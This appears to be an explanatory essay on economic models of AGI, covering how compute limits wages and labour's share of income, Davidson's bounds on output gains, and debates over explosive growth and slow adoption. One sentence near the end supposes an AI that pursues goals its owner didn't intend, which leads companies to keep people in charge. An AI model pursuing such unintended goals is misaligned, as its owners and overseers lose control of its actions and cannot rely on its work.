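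A worker's wage equals A, the output from one more unit of compute, multiplied by the compute needed to replace them at the most compute-intensive task in their field. When compute is scarce, wages limit what employers will pay for a chip. In Restrepo's long run, employers will pay a person no more than it costs to rent the chips that could do the same work. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and can do an hour of someone's work in half an hour, nobody will pay that person more than $1 for the hour.

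Restrepo's equation also limits labour's share of income. That share can't exceed labour's share of all the compute in the economy, counting each person as the compute needed to replace them. With R AI workers for every human worker, labour's share of income is at most 1 ÷ (1 + R), which is 50% at a ratio of 1, 9% at a ratio of 10 and 1% at a ratio of 100. This limit applies once AI can do all bottleneck work, including physical work. Restrepo counts the energy needed for physical work as part of compute.

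Output then grows as fast as compute. If AI also does science, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate for the US economy that puts 1/β at about 0.32, so output would grow about a third faster than compute. Output would not grow explosively unless compute did.

A shortage of compute also makes the transition gentler. In each field, AI first takes over the tasks that need the least compute, and workers gradually move to the rest. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms instead, a job can disappear as soon as AI learns to do it. Restrepo expects wages to jump up and down in that case, and some workers to earn a large temporary premium because AI can't do their work yet.

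### The race between automation and machines

Restrepo assumes a path for the growth of compute. Korinek and Suh instead model people who save part of their income and invest it in machines, including compute. In their model, wages depend on whether this investment keeps up with automation.

Suppose machines could do K units of work and people could do L. People earn more than machines as long as the automated share of tasks is below K ÷ (K + L). If machines and people could do equal amounts of work, that limit is 50%. If machines could do ten times as much as people, it is 91%. Above the limit, so few tasks are left for people that some people do the same work as machines, for the same return. Wages can therefore collapse well before full automation.

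The stock of machines also determines how much output rises. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, going from no automation to full automation only doubles output if there are equal amounts of machines and labour, but raises it elevenfold if there are ten times as many machines. Their simulations start closer to the present, with 61% of tasks automated and machines able to do 4.6 times as much work as people. If AI could suddenly do all the other tasks, and nobody built more machines, their equations imply that output would rise by 31% and wages would fall by 64%. The larger gains come from building more machines afterwards, with long-run growth of 18% a year.

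Wages can keep rising if there are always some tasks that only people can do. With the values in these simulations, wages grow fastest if the share of such tasks shrinks by 9% a year, and collapse if it shrinks by more than 18% a year. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover after about nine years, when there are enough machines to make human labour scarce again.

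Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before, because they could always form a separate zone without AI and go on producing as they used to. But compute is the only kind of machine in his model, and his economy before AGI has none, so the result doesn't guarantee today's wages, which people earn with the help of many machines. It is consistent with Korinek and Suh's model, where wages also never fall below what people would earn without machines, but collapse to exactly that level, far below a modern wage. Restrepo also acknowledges that his argument fails if production depends on other scarce resources.

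### How much would abundant AI add?

Unlimited compute doesn't mean unlimited output if AI can do only some of the work. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gives a lower and an upper limit for the gain when AI does a share x of all tasks:

- at least 1 ÷ (1 − x);
- at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 + 1/−ρ).

The lower limit assumes that AI only keeps pace with people. If AI takes over half of the tasks, people can put twice as much work into each of the others, and output doubles if AI matches that on its half. The upper limit assumes unlimited AI work on the automated tasks. How much that helps depends on ρ, which measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for too little of another. The more negative ρ is, the more the remaining human tasks limit output. At Davidson's best guess of −0.5, the upper limit is the cube of the lower one. Output is then multiplied by between 1.25 and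 about 2 if AI takes over a fifth of all tasks, between 2 and 8 for half, and between 4 and 64 for three quarters.

These formulas leave out physical equipment. In Davidson's full model, some tasks require it, whether people or AI do them. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs doing all cognitive work, with no additional equipment, would raise world output about sixfold. Progress in chip design could increase about 100-fold, because he expects equipment to limit it much less.

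Davidson gives only the limits, but the same kind of equation also works for a finite number of AI workers. The middle column of results assumes that machines account for about 41% of output, which reproduces his sixfold guess.

| AI workers per human worker | Output if AI can do half of all tasks | Output if AI does all cognitive tasks, with no extra machines | Output if AI can do everything and machines are no limit |
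|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.08 times | 1.05 times | 1.08 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 4.6 times | 2.9 times | 11 times |
| 100 | 6.6 times | 4.6 times | 101 times |
| Unlimited | 8 times | 6 times | Unlimited |

Epoch's median estimate is that the chips of 2026 could run 0.08 AI workers per person. At that ratio, output would rise by only 5% to 8%, even if AI could do everything, and the shortage of compute would matter far more than any other bottleneck. Above about ten AI workers per person, other bottlenecks would matter far more than compute, unless machines grew along with AI. If nobody built more machines, going from ten AI workers per person to an unlimited number would only double output.

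### Would economic growth explode?

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30% in a year, about ten times the usual rate. Davidson's sixfold increase would meet that definition if it happened within about seven years. Over 20 years, it would mean growth of only 9% a year. Explosive growth could last longer only if the economy built machines as fast as it added AI workers.

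Erdil and Besiroglu think this could happen because AI would turn labour into something the economy can invest in. Today, a company can spend its profits on more machines but not on making more people. With AGI, extra output could be spent on more chips, which would do more work and produce more output. This is the main difference from Restrepo's model, in which extra output doesn't make compute grow faster.

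In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year even without new technology if one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. Using 1e15 FLOP/s for a human brain and 2023 hardware prices, they estimate the cost at $15,000, so the required savings rate is 20%, which is normal for a rich country.

That calculation is too favourable, because $15,000 pays for only about a year of computing, while they use it in their equation as the cost of a lasting worker. Three years of computing would cost $45,000 and require a savings rate of 43%. But AI workers may need much less compute than the brain-based estimate. At Epoch's median of 15 workers per H100-equivalent, three years of hardware and electricity would cost about $4,000 per worker and require a savings rate of only 8%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that fast depreciation could double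 the required rate. They also leave out the cost of robots.

Building other machines fast enough would be harder. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with peaks of about 15%, and Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could help double that peak rate. They don't expect land or energy to stop growth early on, since the world uses only about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. After considering nine objections, they conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives. They note that existing hardware could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent workers at most, too few for a large immediate jump in output.

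Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, is more confident. In his 2026 draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, he argues that things would "go bananas" if computers could do every human task, including physical tasks through robots. His example starts with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs, all in the US, and their number doubles every year. He assumes a standard model in which two thirds of income goes to labour.

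He calculates that output would rise by a third each year, but in that model doubling the workforce raises output by 59%. US growth would start at about 24% in the first year, because the country's 165 million human workers don't double, and would rise towards 59% as AGIs came to outnumber people. If the same AGIs worked all over the world, they would add only about 2% to output in the first year, and their number would have to double five times to almost match the number of human workers. The date when rapid growth began would therefore vary by several years, depending on where the AGIs worked and how many there were at the start.

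Cunningham also responds to papers by Jones and Gans that predict modest effects because some tasks will remain bottlenecks. He argues that if AI can't do those tasks, it isn't yet AGI. That is true by his definition, but Davidson's concern about machines remains, because an AI that can do all cognitive work may still have to wait for factories and robots. Another objection is that humans are already close to the limits of intelligence. Cunningham replies that his example depends only on the number of AI workers, who needn't be smarter than people.

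Cunningham discusses a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts predicted that rapid AI progress by 2030 would cause only 1.5% of extra growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with slow progress. The survey's rapid scenario includes AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which Cunningham finds hard to reconcile with so little extra growth. The experts may expect bottlenecks or slow adoption to last for decades, but the models above give no reason to expect such a small effect if there are enough chips and robots.

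### Being able to replace workers and replacing them

Even with enough chips for AI to do all cognitive work, people might keep doing much of it for years, because organisations have to change how they work, check that AI is reliable and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Davidson's simulations leave out these delays. In their median case, world output doubles every 0.7 years in the last year before full automation, which he considers too fast.

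Cunningham argues that slow adoption wouldn't prevent a boom. In his example, potential output doubles every year, but the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. After five years, potential output would be 32 times its starting level, and actual output almost three times. But actual output would still be less than a tenth of potential output, and people could still be doing much of the work that AI was able to do. He assumes that output catches up faster when the gap is larger, which may not hold if there is a limit to how quickly companies can reorganise.

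More compute would shorten some of these delays. It would make AI cheaper, giving companies more to gain from switching. It could also run the AIs that test new systems and rewrite procedures. Davidson expects adoption to be fastest in AI research and chip production, which have fewer regulations and no customers to reassure. AI could therefore help increase the supply of compute well before it replaced many office workers.

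Regulation could limit how much human work AI replaces even if compute were abundant. For example, a government could require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold back the whole economy for decades. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and plans until the government gave up the policy in the 1840s. Abundant compute would increase both the profits from evading a ban on AI and the number of places where someone could run it. Limits on large training runs might be easier to enforce, because those runs need many chips in one place.

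Some people might prefer human service even when AI is better and cheaper. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep for people, such as priest and judge, "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing. Restrepo thinks that more compute could often overcome this preference. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. His argument is convincing when people care mainly about the result, but weaker when they value having a person do it. Computers play better chess than any person, for example, but people still pay to watch human champions.

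Even a strong preference for human labour needn't prevent a large rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people insist on human labour for a quarter of all tasks, and other goods are a poor substitute for what those tasks produce. Unlimited AI on the other three quarters would still raise output eightfold. Human workers could move into the quarter reserved for them, so most people might still have jobs even though AI did most of the work.

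AI that is capable but unreliable would also leave work for people. More compute helps if several AIs can catch one another's mistakes, but it helps less if all the copies make the same mistake or the AI pursues goals its owner didn't intend. Erdil and Besiroglu note that companies might then choose not to use AI widely, even without regulation, or might keep people in charge of important decisions. Those people could become a bottleneck.

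Finally, the developer might not release the AGI. Davidson's forecasts don't account for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months for fear of a catastrophe. Extra compute wouldn't remove that fear, and might increase it by making a release more dangerous.

A developer could also withhold the AGI because the developer's chips were worth more for its own research than for replacing other companies' workers. More compute would help, since the developer could do its research and still have chips to spare. Restrepo derives the share of compute that an efficient economy would devote to science in the long run. If compute grows by 30% a year, ideas get harder to find at the rate mentioned earlier, and people value the future as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, that share is about 12%. It would be higher at first if many discoveries were within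 reach, which would leave less compute for everyone else's work in the early years of AGI.
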